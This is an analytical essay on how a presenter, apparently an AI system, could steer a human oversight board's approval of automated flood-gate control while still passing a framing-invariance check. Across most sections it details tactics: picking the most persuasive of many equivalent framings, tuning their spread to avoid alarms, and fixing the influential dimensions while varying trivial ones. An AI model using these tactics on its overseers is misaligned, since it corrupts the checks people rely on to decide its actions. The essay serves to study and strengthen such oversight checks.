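LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, measured both kinds of response in one experiment. They gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both versions of two problems, with unrelated tasks in between. The two versions of the disease problem came about 50 minutes apart. The other problem was a choice between two political candidates, and its versions differed in which candidate represented the status quo. Those versions came about 25 minutes apart. LeBoeuf and Shafir also changed the names of the options between versions, so that a repeated name would not reveal that the versions were equivalent.

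Among the students' first answers to the disease problem, 25 percent chose the gamble under the "saved" wording and 57 percent under the "die" wording, a gap of 32 percentage points. Yet 72 percent of the students chose the same option both times in that problem, and 62 percent did in the election problem. Taken alone, those two figures would suggest that wording had little effect on most students.

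In the same experiment, the effect looks much smaller when each person answers twice. In the disease problem, 28 percent of people changed their answer, three quarters of them in the direction the wording would predict and one quarter in the opposite direction. The net effect is therefore 14 points, less than half the gap between first answers. In the election problem, the net effect is about 5 points, compared with a gap of 16 between first answers.

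| Problem | Gap between people's first answers | Net effect when the same people answered both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 32 points | 14 points |
| Election | 16 points | About 5 points |

Some of the students who answered consistently probably had a firm preference. But firm preferences would also reduce the gap between first answers, so they cannot explain the difference between the two columns.

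LeBoeuf and Shafir divided the students by their score on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy effortful thinking. In the disease problem, 79 percent of the high scorers gave consistent answers, compared with 65 percent of the low scorers, but the wording affected the first answers of both groups equally. LeBoeuf and Shafir call the high scorers' consistency "an artifact of sorts". An organisation that recruits thoughtful overseers may therefore see more passes on the framing check without getting verdicts that depend less on the wording.

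Asking people to justify their choices did not reduce framing effects much either. In a separate study by LeBoeuf and Shafir, 365 students each saw one version of several problems, and half had to justify their choices. All seven problems produced framing effects. The researchers ran 28 tests of whether justification or a person's enjoyment of thinking changed those effects. Only one result was statistically significant, and in that case justification was associated with a larger framing effect.

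Showing the framings side by side may not avoid the problem. *Framing, Fast and Slow*, a 2021 conference poster by Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, reported an experiment with 1,846 participants and six types of framing problem. Participants who saw both versions of a problem together answered more consistently than those who saw them in sessions at least 24 hours apart. But in a follow-up on gambles, people who read the gain version first on the page were more likely to choose the certain option in both versions. Lawson and colleagues concluded that people seemed to settle on an answer to the first version and match the second to it.

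The order of the framings can therefore decide the flood-gate board's verdict. Suppose the board would rate four framings at 55, 45, 43 and 37 if it saw each one separately. The average is 45 and the spread is 18, so the check would send the case on. Now suppose the same people rate all four in that order, and each later rating moves only a fifth of the way from the first rating to the one they would otherwise have given. The ratings become 55, 53, 52.6 and 51.4. The spread is now 3.6, so the check passes, and the board approves with an average of 53. If they read the framings in the reverse order, the check still passes, but the average is 38.6 and the board refuses. The one-fifth figure is invented, and the experiments measured choices more than ratings, so the size of the effect on a real board is unknown.

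Separate panels avoid carry-over but need many more people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the highest and lowest mean ratings among four panels of five people would differ by about 14 points on average, even if all the panels read the same text. With a tolerance of 5 points, the check would reject most sound verdicts. Reducing that average difference to about 2.5 points would take about 150 people per panel.

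A less demanding arrangement follows the analysis that LeBoeuf and Shafir used. Different members of the board start with different framings, and the organisation compares only their first ratings. A board of eight would have two first ratings per framing, far too few to detect a shift of 5 points in one case. Over many similar cases, though, the organisation could use the first ratings to check whether a presenter's framings tend to move the board by more than the repeated ratings suggest.

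## Framings that all push the verdict the same way

A presenter that wants the flood-gate request approved doesn't have to lie or leave anything out. It can write many equivalent framings, estimate how far each would move the board's rating, and show the board the four with the highest estimates. Four such framings might read:

- "The automated system keeps the city dry in 92 of 100 severe storms, and present operation in 85. When the automated system fails, the failure is harder to reverse."
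- "The automated system would cut floods by 47 percent, from 15 in 100 severe storms to 8. When it fails, the failure is harder to reverse."
- "Present operation floods the city nearly twice as often as the automated system, in 15 of 100 severe storms against 8. When the automated system fails, the failure is harder to reverse."
- "The automated system would reduce the number of floods in 100 severe storms by 7, from 15 to 8. When it fails, the failure is harder to reverse."

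A reader can work out all three facts on the sheet from any one of these four framings, so each passes the derivability test. They look varied because they mix counts of dry storms with counts of floods, and percentages with plain numbers. But all four compare the automated system with present operation, which presents the difference as a gain, and put the awkward fact last. The board never sees a framing that opens with the failures, or one that compares the 8 floods with a perfect record.

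Nobody has tested these sentences on a board, and intuition may be a poor guide to which ones would help the presenter. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes a medical trial in which the odds of a favourable assessment fell by more than half when results were reported as the proportions of patients who survived. The first framing on the list, "Dry in 92, against 85", has the same form, so it might lower the rating. To select framings by how they shift the rating, a presenter has to predict or measure those shifts.

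### The top four of a hundred

Suppose the pool holds 100 framings, and their shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points around the board's average of 45. Suppose also that the presenter predicts every shift perfectly, and leave out the noise in the ratings. The formula in Royston (1982) gives the expected value of the r-th largest of n draws from a standard bell curve:

E(r, n) = n! / ((r − 1)! (n − r)!) × ∫ x (1 − Φ(x))^(r−1) Φ(x)^(n−r) φ(x) dx

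Here φ is the height of the curve at x, and Φ is the probability of a draw below x. For n = 100, the four largest values are about 2.51, 2.15, 1.95 and 1.80 standard deviations above the average. At 5 points per standard deviation, the shifts are 12.5, 10.7, 9.7 and 9.0, so the board's ratings are 57.5, 55.7, 54.7 and 54.0.

Those ratings average 55.5, and the average over the pool is 45, so the set leans by 10.5 points. The spread is 3.5, within the tolerance of 5, so the check accepts the average. The board then approves a request that it would turn down if it used the pool average.

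Those are expected values, and in about 80 percent of such pools the top four framings lie within 5 points of each other. When they don't, the presenter can drop the highest and use the fifth instead. The framings ranked second to fifth have an expected lean of 9.5 points and a spread of only 2.3, so the presenter loses about a point of lean but is more likely to pass the check.

Now suppose the presenter has no interest in the outcome and draws four framings at random. The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists the expected spread between the highest and lowest of four draws from a bell curve as 2.059 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected spread is 10.3 points. Only about 11 percent of random sets have a spread under 5 points.

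So the check passes the selected set about 80 percent of the time and the honest set about 11 percent of the time. If 10 out of 100 presenters select by shift and the other 90 draw at random, about 8 of the first group and between 9 and 10 of the second will pass. Presenters that select by shift therefore make up 46 percent of those that pass, up from 10 percent of the original 100.

Selected sets would still pass more often than random ones under a looser tolerance. At 15 points, practically every selected set would pass, compared with about 85 percent of random sets. The check rejects only sets whose spread is too large, and selected sets tend to have smaller spreads, so in this pool no tolerance would reject them more often than random sets.

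Because the pass rate is low, an organisation that rewards a presenter for passing, or trains it on whether it passes, also pushes it towards narrow sets, even if the presenter doesn't care about the verdict. A narrow set doesn't have to lean, because all four framings could get ratings close to the average. But the presenter would by then be choosing framings by the ratings it expects them to get, which is most of the skill it needs to steer.

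### What changes when the assumptions change

Perfect prediction is the least realistic assumption. If the presenter's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the true shifts, the four framings it predicts will do best will still do better than average, but by half as much as with perfect prediction, so the lean falls to about 5 points. The ratings will also vary almost as widely as they would with four randomly chosen framings, because the predictions miss part of each shift.

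| Source of the four framings | Lean | Expected spread | Chance of a pass | Chance of a pass with an average of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0 on average | 10.3 | 11% | 0.2% |
| Selection, correlation 0.5 | 5.3 | About 9 | 15% | About 8% |
| Selection, correlation 0.8 | 8.4 | About 7 | About 28% | About 27% |
| Selection, perfect prediction | 10.5 | 3.5 | 80% | 80% |

The last column gives the presenter's chance of success. The check usually stops a mediocre predictor but rarely stops a very good one, so it protects least against the presenters that can steer the board furthest. When it does stop a mediocre predictor, the case goes to a hearing, but nobody has a particular reason to suspect selection, since most honest sets fail too.

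A larger pool of framings also helps the presenter. With perfect prediction and the same standard deviation, the top four framings lean by 6.7 points with a spread of 4.7 when chosen from 20, and by about 14.6 points with a spread of about 2.8 when chosen from 1,000. The lean grows slowly with pool size, but the spread also shrinks, and generating the extra drafts with a language model takes very little compute.

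The variation within the pool matters more than the number of framings in it. If the standard deviation is 1 point, random sets have an expected spread of about 2 points, and nearly all of them pass the check. Selecting the top four from 100 then raises the board's rating by only about 2 points, from 45 to 47, and the board still refuses. Selection in such a pool can change the outcome only for requests already within about 2 points of approval.

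The bell curve is a simplifying assumption, and the pool may instead have a long upper tail, with a few framings far more persuasive than the rest. If the tail has the shape of an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation of 5, the top four have an expected spread of 9.2 points, the same as a random four, and will usually fail the check. A presenter that knows the shifts and the tolerance can still pass by skipping the two most persuasive framings and using the third to the sixth, which have an expected spread of 3.9 points and lean by about 11.

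### Correcting for the selection

If the organisation knew exactly how the presenter selected framings, it could correct for the bias and might even get a better estimate than random framings would give. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees n random observations with one who sees the n highest of a larger number k. When the noise follows a bell curve, the evaluator who sees the selected observations and expects the selection makes better decisions. This is because selection makes the observations more concentrated, and the evaluator can allow for the upward shift it also causes. With exponential noise, selection makes the evaluator's decisions worse.

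In the flood-gate example, an organisation that knew it was looking at the top four of 100 framings could recover the 45 by subtracting 10.5 from the average of 55.5. Its estimate would typically be off by about 1.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the average of four random framings.

To make this correction, the board would need to know the size of the pool, the standard deviation, the shape of the curve and the presenter's skill, and mistakes about these can lead to large errors. If the presenter had screened 1,000 framings, the average would be about 59.6, and subtracting 10.5 would leave an estimate of 49 where the truth is 45. If the presenter had drawn its framings at random, the same correction would turn a fair 45 into 34.5. An earlier version of the paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), adds that uncertainty about k, the pool size, tends to hurt the evaluator, although a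 selected sample can still beat a random one. A flood-gate board will normally face this uncertainty, because a presenter can write and discard a thousand drafts without anyone noticing.

The 2018 version also shows that selection can help an evaluator who doesn't know it is happening. If she starts out strongly inclined to reject, the inflated observations lead her to accept more proposals in every state of the world, and the benefit from the extra good proposals may outweigh the harm from the extra bad ones. This could conceivably apply to a board that refuses nearly everything, but it offers little reassurance to an organisation that set up the board to stop bad proposals.

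### Is a very small spread suspicious?

Ratings of 57.5, 55.7, 54.7 and 54.0 could have arisen in at least two ways. In one, the board's ratings average 45 across the pool of framings, with a standard deviation of 5, and the presenter picked the top four. In the other, the board favours the request, with ratings that average about 55.5 and have a standard deviation of 1.7, and the presenter picked four at random. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of the four ratings is 3.5 in both cases. The four ratings aren't enough to distinguish the cases, because the difference lies in framings that the board hasn't rated. Having the board rate one more framing, drawn at random from the pool, would probably show which case is true, since the rating should be near 45 in the first and near 55 in the second.

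The spread is informative if the organisation already knows roughly how much wording moves this board on this kind of request. Suppose earlier cases showed that the standard deviation is about 5. A random set would then have a spread of 3.5 or less only about 4 percent of the time, against about 56 percent for the top four of 100. An organisation that thought one presenter in ten selected by shift should now put the probability that this one did at about 60 percent. That is a good reason to ask for more framings before anyone opens the gates to the automated system, though it isn't proof.

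A small spread has several weaknesses as a routine alarm. The organisation may not know the standard deviation for a given case, and boards plausibly have firmer views on some requests than on others. Treating every small spread as suspect would flag the stable judgements that the check is supposed to find.

A presenter that knows about the alarm can also avoid it. In the example, it could keep its top three framings and replace the fourth with one rated 52.6. The spread would rise from 3.5 to 4.9, still within the tolerance, and the average would fall from 55.5 to 55.1. If the organisation rejects spreads above 5 and is suspicious of spreads below 3, the presenter can aim for a spread between 3 and 5 while losing little of its lean.

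A spread can be narrow for reasons unrelated to selection. People who rate several framings in a row may repeat their first answer, as many of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students seem to have done. Random variation in the ratings helps a little in detecting this. If the same person's ratings of the same text vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest and lowest of four ratings should differ by about 2 points on average, even when wording has no effect. A presenter that can predict how framings shift ratings still can't predict this variation, so spreads consistently below 2 would suggest that the ratings aren't independent.

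The alarm is probably more useful over a run of cases. In a pool with a standard deviation of 5, a presenter that draws framings at random should pass about 2 checks in 20. If it passes 15, either the board is much steadier than the organisation believed or the presenter is choosing its framings. The organisation can find out which by having the board rate some framings the presenter didn't pick.

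### Benefits in one format, harms in another

Medical journal articles are a well-documented example of people describing benefits and harms in different formats. Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of one disease from 4 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 and raises the risk of another, equally serious disease from 2 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. The two changes cancel out, but a writer can say that the treatment "halves the risk" of the first disease and causes "2 additional cases per 1,000" of the second. Both statements are true, but the benefit looks much bigger than the harm.

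Sedrakyan and Shih (2007), in *Improving depiction of benefits and harms*, reviewed articles in high-impact medical journals. One in three of the studies that reported both benefits and harms used different metrics for the two. They call this result preliminary, and it covers any mismatch, including those that would exaggerate the harms. They warn that uneven presentation is likely to bias readers towards whichever side gets the more impressive numbers.

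*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (2023) defines mismatched reporting as describing benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones. It cites research that found this in cancer screening guidelines about half the time. One example is from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues screening recommendations. The Task Force wrote that sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel, "reduced the risk of death by 59%", and gave the risk of a perforated bowel as about 1 in 1,000 to 10,000 examinations.

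The format affects decisions. The same drug can be described as cutting the relative risk of death by 50 percent, as reducing the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, or as saving one life for every 100 patients treated. According to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*, clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug when they see the first description than when they see either of the others.

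The precedent differs from the flood-gate case in two ways. A relative risk without a baseline would fail the derivability test, and these counts don't show that anyone chose the formats to persuade. Authors may have just followed the habits of their field. The second difference makes the example more worrying, if anything, because a large professional literature produced a lopsided pattern without a presenter that predicted readers' reactions and chose framings based on those predictions.

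The same thing could happen within a single framing. If the fact sheet included the number of irreversible failures, a presenter could describe the benefit as "47 percent fewer floods" and the harm as "one more irreversible failure per 1,000 storms". The framing would count as equivalent as long as the baselines appeared somewhere in the text. Four framings that followed this pattern would be consistent with each other, and all would lean towards approval.

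### Whether framing effects are large enough to matter

All of this depends on the standard deviation of the shifts, and the figure of 5 points is invented. A sceptic could reasonably call it too high, citing the smaller effects found by Gaines and by Klein and colleagues in their versions of the disease problem. For politics, Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments on several types of framing in *Real, but Limited* and concluded that the effects exist but are limited.

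Some experiments detect no effect of framing. In one trial in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, 91 students read summaries of medical evidence with the results worded either positively or negatively. The two groups didn't differ detectably in how effective they thought the treatments were, whether they wanted their doctor to offer the treatments, or how ready they were to use them.

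That trial does not rule out a framing effect large enough to matter in the flood-gate case. It measured perceived effectiveness on a scale from 3 to 30, and the negative wording scored 1.5 points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.3 to 3.4. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is a difference of about 6 points, with an interval from about −1 to 13. The interval includes zero, but it also includes the 5 points needed to move the board from 45 to 50.

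These studies also don't measure the effect that the presenter exploits. An experiment usually compares two wordings that the researchers picked in advance, and a meta-analysis averages many such comparisons. The presenter selects the few wordings out of a hundred that push one decision furthest in the intended direction. Even if the typical shift is small, these few can have a much larger effect than average when the pool is varied. To estimate how much larger, an organisation would need the standard deviation of the shift across a large pool of equivalent framings, which studies of single contrasts don't provide.

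If that number really is small, the damage is small but not zero. Suppose the board's average ratings for different requests are spread evenly between 30 and 60. A presenter that always shows the top four of 100 framings would turn about 7 percent of all requests from refusals into approvals if the standard deviation were 1, and about 35 percent if it were 5, before the check stops any of them.

People also differ in how framing affects them. For example, some of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students changed their answers in the opposite direction to the one we would expect from the wording. A presenter that knows only how people react in general should therefore do badly at steering any particular overseer.

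For a single overseer this is a real protection, but a panel loses most of it. Suppose each framing has a shared shift, which affects everyone alike and has a standard deviation of 3 points, and a personal shift, which differs from member to member and has a standard deviation of 8. The presenter knows the shared shifts and nothing about the individuals. Selecting the top four of 100 by shared shift gives an expected lean of 6.3 points whether one person or fifty people rate the request. The spread behaves very differently:

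| Number of overseers | Lean | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | About 17 |
| 8 | 6.3 | About 6 |
| 50 | 6.3 | About 3 |

The check nearly always fails with one overseer, because personal reactions scatter the ratings, but it usually passes with fifty, because those reactions average out and the shared shift remains. A bigger panel is the obvious way to get steadier ratings, but here it also removes the variation that would have exposed the presenter. A presenter that had also kept each member's past ratings could predict some of the personal shifts.

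The evidence is mixed on whether expert panels are harder to move. In some experiments, clinical experience and firm prior views about a treatment weaken framing effects on doctors. But the trial that I.M. Matters describes found doctors about as vulnerable as patients. This surprised the researchers, who had expected doctors to be less impressed by a relative reduction in mortality presented without an absolute risk, and to subtract the number of patients who survived from the total to find how many died.

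Expertise probably protects people best when they have judged many similar cases and have a view before they read the description. A board of hydraulic engineers may have such a view about gate maintenance, but if asked whether software should operate the gates with nobody confirming, most of them would be forming an opinion as they read. An organisation that relies on its experts' resistance to framing can test it by having them rate a few practice requests under framings from a varied pool. If the standard deviation across framings is near 1, choosing the framings can shift the ratings only a little. If it is near 5, the experts' agreement across four framings chosen by the presenter is weak evidence that the wording didn't produce the verdict.

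## Framings that differ only in ways that do not matter

A presenter can steer the flood-gate board if it knows which features of a description the board reacts to. It doesn't need to predict how the board would rate each framing. It keeps those features in the form that favours approval and varies the rest. The board then sees four descriptions that look quite different and gives them nearly the same rating.

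A dimension of a framing, such as order or typography, is relevant if changing it moves this overseer's verdict on this decision. Few changes of wording will have exactly no effect, so a dimension counts as irrelevant here if its effect is tiny compared with the tolerance of 5 points.

### A pool with five dimensions

The flood-gate table listed two versions of each of five dimensions, which combine into a pool of 32 framings. Suppose that each dimension moves the board's rating up or down by a fixed amount, and that the amounts simply add up:

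rating = 45 ± 4 ± 3 ± 0.3 ± 0.2 ± 0.1

| Dimension | Effect on the rating | Share of the variance across the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome wording | ±4 | 64% |
| Comparison point | ±3 | 36% |
| Order | ±0.3 | 0.4% |
| Names | ±0.2 | 0.2% |
| Typography | ±0.1 | 0.04% |

These effects are invented. The variance of the shifts is 16 + 9 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 25.14, so the standard deviation is about 5, the same as in the earlier pool of 100 framings. The ratings across all 32 framings range from 37.4 to 52.6, a spread of 15.2.

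Now suppose the presenter uses the favourable outcome wording and the favourable comparison point in every framing. Eight framings do this, with ratings from 51.4 to 52.6, so any four of them have a spread of at most 1.2. One set of four, which uses each version of the other three dimensions twice, has ratings of 52.6, 52.0, 51.8 and 51.6. The average is 52, a lean of 7 points, so the board approves the request.

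Noise aside, this method always passes the check, unlike picking the top four of 100 framings. Four framings drawn at random from the 32 would pass about 5 percent of the time, and would pass with an average of 50 or more about 0.2 percent of the time.

The presenter needs to know only which outcome wording and which comparison point the board prefers. Predictions based on those two preferences alone would have a correlation of 0.997 with the true shifts. Ranking all 32 framings perfectly would raise the average only from 52 to 52.3. The two preferences may also hold for the board's next request, whereas a ranking of framings is useful only for the request they describe.

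### Why the set looks varied

Counting the framings doesn't reveal the problem. With 50 names, 20 typefaces and all 6 possible orders of the three facts, the presenter could produce 6,000 framings. The spread would still be at most 1.2 as long as the new versions had effects as small as the old ones.

Measuring how different the texts look could be actively misleading. Compare these three:

- "With System A, the city stays dry in 92 of 100 severe storms, 7 more than the 85 under present operation. When the system fails, the failure is harder to reverse."
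- "Failures of the Northgate controller are harder to reverse. With the controller in charge, the city stays dry in 92 of 100 severe storms, 7 more than the 85 under present operation."
- "With System A, the city floods in 8 of 100 severe storms, 7 fewer than the 15 under present operation. When the system fails, the failure is harder to reverse."

The second text changes the name in the first and reverses its order, but in the model their ratings differ by at most 1 point. The third text replaces only five words of the first, and their ratings differ by 8 points. Software that counted changed or moved words would probably score the first and second texts as more different than the first and third.

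A better measure is coverage, the share of the variance across the pool that comes from the dimensions the set varies. The presenter's set varies three of the five dimensions, or 60 percent of them, but its coverage is 0.14/25.14, or about 0.6 percent. The calculation borrows from a standard statistic that Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, describe for mathematical models. If a model has inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and produces the output y, the first-order sensitivity index of input i is

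Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y).

The index divides the variance of the average output as xᵢ changes by the total variance of the output. If the inputs are independent, it gives the expected fraction by which fixing xᵢ would reduce the total variance. The presenter fixes the outcome wording and the comparison point, which removes 99.4 percent of the variance that the check was supposed to detect.

### Changing one input at a time

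Statisticians know of a similar fault in sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's output depends on each input. Many modellers set every input to a central value, then change one at a time while holding the others fixed. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, offer a geometric proof that this is inefficient.

The possible combinations of a model's three inputs can be represented as points in a cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and varies one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points the analyst can reach lie within a sphere that just touches the faces and fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere contains less than 0.25 percent of the combinations. In a review of 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas, Saltelli and colleagues found that 42 percent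 failed to explore the space of inputs properly.

The geometry doesn't apply exactly to the flood-gate dimensions, which have only two versions each, but the counting is similar. If the organisation starts from one framing and tries only changes to a single dimension of it, it reaches 6 of the 32 framings, including the first. With ten dimensions, it would reach 11 of 1,024, or about 1 percent.

For the five-dimension pool, those 6 framings would be enough. The effects add up, so changing only the outcome wording would reveal its full 8-point difference, and changing only the comparison point would reveal its 6 points. One-at-a-time analysis goes wrong when the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. The presenter's set has a more basic defect, because it never changes the two inputs that matter. Saltelli and colleagues also warn that an analysis doesn't explore the uncertainty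 in any assumption the analyst doesn't vary.

### Which choices belong in a multiverse analysis

Multiverse analysis is closer to the invariance check. Researchers have to make many choices when they analyse data, such as which cases to exclude and how to measure an outcome. In a multiverse analysis, they list the defensible options for each choice, run the analysis for every combination, and see whether the conclusion holds. Each combination is a specification, much as each combination of versions on the five dimensions is a framing. Liu, Kale and colleagues (2020) point out in *Boba* that deciding which options are reasonable still involves a lot of subjective judgement.

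Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, give criteria for that judgement. They divide choices into three types:

- Type E, where the options are equivalent for practical purposes and the choice between them is arbitrary. These belong together in one multiverse.
- Type N, where there are principled reasons to think that the options are not equivalent, for example because one measure is more reliable than another. The worse options should stay out.
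- Type U, where nobody knows enough to say. Researchers should explore these choices separately and treat the results as tentative.

Del Giudice and Gangestad worry mainly that unjustified specifications will far outnumber justified ones. Five choices with two options each produce 32 specifications, and if only one option per choice is justified, only 1 of the 32, or 3 percent, is fully justified. With three options each, the figure is 0.4 percent. The large number of specifications can also make the analysis look more exhaustive and authoritative than it is.

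Their criteria would exclude a framing that misstates the facts, much as the derivability test does. They wouldn't exclude a set of framings that vary only in typefaces and names, because those choices are almost entirely arbitrary. The criteria can therefore remove bad framings without ensuring that the remaining ones differ in ways that matter.

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this gap with a thought experiment. A researcher calculates the average of a billion observations, then recalculates it a million times, each time leaving out a different observation near the average. These million specifications all give practically the same result. Even leaving out an observation one standard deviation from the average would move the result by only about a billionth of a standard deviation. The researcher therefore learns nothing from the agreement about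 choices that could have changed the average.

They also describe the opposite error, in which researchers include so many poor specifications that a sound result looks fragile. They cite a critique that most of the 3.6 billion specifications in one study were inferior. A presenter could exploit this error too. If an honest set of framings would lead the board to refuse at 45, adding one confusing but technically equivalent framing could push the spread above 5 and send the case to a hearing, where the request might do better.

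Linde and colleagues recommend a mix of choices about data, measurement and statistical method. For framings, the equivalent would be a mix of content wording, structure and presentation. This is a sensible precaution, but a set of framings could include all three kinds of variation and still leave out the comparison point. Linde and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding which choices matter gives the researcher another opportunity to influence the result, and they recommend registering the choices in advance.

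Plots of multiverse results can also make a choice look more important than it is. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, examine a reanalysis of a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. In one type of plot, the choice that takes up the most space does so because it has the most options, and it doesn't appear to have much influence. A presenter that offered the board twelve names for the system and one comparison point would likewise make the choice of name look more important than it is.

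### What happened when AI agents checked published claims

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents to test how much published results depend on choices that the papers did not emphasize. They first ran a pilot in which 150 Claude Code agents, AI systems that write and run their own analysis code, independently tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. One hypothesis concerned the trend in trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found a typical fall of 4.6 percent. This choice explained 95 percent of the variance in the agents' estimates.

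Gao and Xiao then gave the task to 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex models, and 34 of them counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year among the Claude agents and only 1.7 among the Codex agents. The choice of measure mattered as much as before, since the one Codex agent that used dollars found a rise of 5.8 percent. The Codex agents agreed mainly because nearly all of them had chosen the same measure, though nobody had arranged this. Four framings written by one language model could also agree because the model made the same choice in each.

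In the main study, Gao and Xiao examined ten papers from the data and code archive of a leading management journal. For each paper, one agent listed the choices the researchers could have made differently, and a second judged which options were valid before anyone had seen a result. A third agent ran the analyses, and a fourth checked its code. The agents listed 1,857 options in total. Each analysis then combined the valid options for the four to eight choices that seemed most consequential, which produced 1,755 specifications in all.

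The published effect usually kept its direction but often lost statistical significance. Eight papers had at least one specification that supported the published conclusion with significance. In each of these papers, a single choice changed the share of supporting specifications by at least 15 percentage points, and in one case by 93. Many of the most influential choices received little or no discussion in the papers.

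In five of the ten papers, the data did not support an explicit statement the paper made about a particular choice. Three of these papers said the choice made no material difference. For example, one paper stated that its results were similar without some of the treated groups, but the estimate fell to roughly zero when the agents left those groups out. Another paper said its conclusion was robust to a different definition of its outcome, but the conclusion held in 58 percent of specifications with the published definition and in 2 percent with the alternative.

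The agents could also miss an important choice. Gao and Xiao had a model from a second company repeat the whole procedure. For one paper, it never proposed a control for existing differences in trend between the groups, which the first run had included in every specification. In the second run, 46 percent of specifications supported the paper's conclusion, compared with 10 percent in the first. In every case they observed, a missing choice made the paper look more robust, although they note that leaving out an option that supports a conclusion would make it look less robust.

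Gao and Xiao write that the patterns they found "do not establish selective reporting or author intent". Authors may have had good reasons they didn't write down, reviewers may have asked for changes, and journals limit space. The agents also make mistakes, and some of the verdicts depended on contested judgements about the right statistical test. Ten papers, only half of them randomly drawn, can't show how common unsupported robustness claims are, but they are enough to show that such a claim can be wrong even when the alternatives that would have tested it are easy to list and run.

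### A dimension that matters only in combination

Whether a dimension is relevant can depend on the others. Suppose the board's rating falls by 6 points when the fact that failures are harder to reverse is the first item in a bulleted list, because it stands out there. It does not stand out at the end of the list, or at the start or end of a paragraph. An organisation that started from a paragraph with the fact at the end, and tested one dimension at a time, would see no effect from changing the order or the typography and would call both irrelevant. In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that may become explosive only for a particular combination of inputs, which one-at-a-time testing would never find.

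Averaging over many framings helps in this example because framings with the fact first would have a lower average rating. It would not help if the effects cancelled out. Suppose the name "System A" raises the rating by 3 points in a list and lowers it by 3 in a paragraph, while "the Northgate controller" does the reverse. Each name and each format then has an average effect of zero, although the rating can differ by 6 points between combinations.

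This is a problem for a common way of measuring which choices matter, fitting a regression that gives each choice its own effect on the result. Linde, Sun and Chan object that such a regression can miss interactions between choices. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) raises the more general concern that the regression is a simplified substitute for the full set of results and gives inaccurate scores if it fits them poorly.

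The organisation should therefore treat a dimension as relevant if varying it changes the verdict under any combination of the other dimensions that the board might see. This is harder to establish than an average effect, and one comparison is not enough to show that a dimension is harmless. The organisation should instead vary several dimensions together, as factorial designs do.

### A dimension that matters only to some overseers

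Suppose the board has eight members, and two of them have had their homes flooded. The outcome wording moves those two members' ratings by ±16 points and doesn't affect the other six, so the board's average moves by ±4, as in the model. If both members miss the meeting, the outcome wording no longer affects the average, so a framing set that keeps the wording fixed omits nothing that matters.

Effects can also cancel out within a board. Suppose one wording raises four members' ratings by 6 points and lowers the other four members' ratings by 6, and the alternative wording does the reverse. The board's average is the same under both wordings, so the check would pass, even though switching wordings moves every member's rating by 12 points. If two members who react the same way were absent, the average of the remaining six would differ by 4 points between the two wordings.

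A list of relevant dimensions is therefore valid only for a particular group and kind of decision. An organisation that compiles one from tests on its staff can't assume that it holds for a board of residents. Keeping each member's ratings as well as the average would at least show when opposite reactions cancel out and leave the average unchanged.

### A lazy but honest presenter

A presenter with no preference about the verdict could produce the same four framings. When the organisation asks for four descriptions, it writes one, then makes the others by changing the name, moving a sentence and reformatting. This satisfies the request with very little effort, and all four descriptions keep the first draft's outcome wording and comparison point.

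If the first draft is equally likely to use either version of each, the board's average will be about 52, 46, 44 or 38, with equal probability. The framings pass the check every time. The average is typically 5 points from 45, which is no closer than the rating of a single framing and about twice as far as the average of four random framings. The board approves the request in a quarter of cases.

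Anyone who reads the framings can see which dimensions the set varies, before the board rates any of them. If the organisation knows from earlier tests which dimensions move this board, it can work out the coverage and reject the set. It can't tell from the four framings whether the presenter was lazy or wanted approval, because the framings could be identical in both cases.

A longer record helps a little in telling a lazy presenter from an interested one. Over 20 requests, a lazy presenter whose first drafts vary would use both favourable versions about 5 times, and an interested one would use both every time. But a consistent pattern might also be a habit. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, 87 percent of the agents running one Claude model chose one type of measure for market efficiency, and every agent running another chose a different type. A language model that always counts dry storms may have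 picked up that habit from its training documents.

The organisation can send the set back and ask for framings that count floods or compare the system with a perfect record, without first settling the question of intent. A lazy presenter would have no reason to object, and an accusation could easily be wrong.

### How the two methods combine

The presenter can make a set of framings lean towards one verdict by choosing framings for how they shift verdicts, or by keeping the relevant dimensions the same in every framing. The organisation needs different evidence to detect each method.

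| | Top four of 100 framings | Two relevant dimensions fixed |
|---|---|---|
| What the presenter must know | The shift of each framing | Which two dimensions matter, and in which direction |
| Lean | 10.5 | 7 |
| Spread | 3.5 on average | At most 1.2 |
| Chance of a pass | 80% | 100% |
| What would reveal it | Ratings of framings the presenter left out | Reading the set with a list of relevant dimensions |

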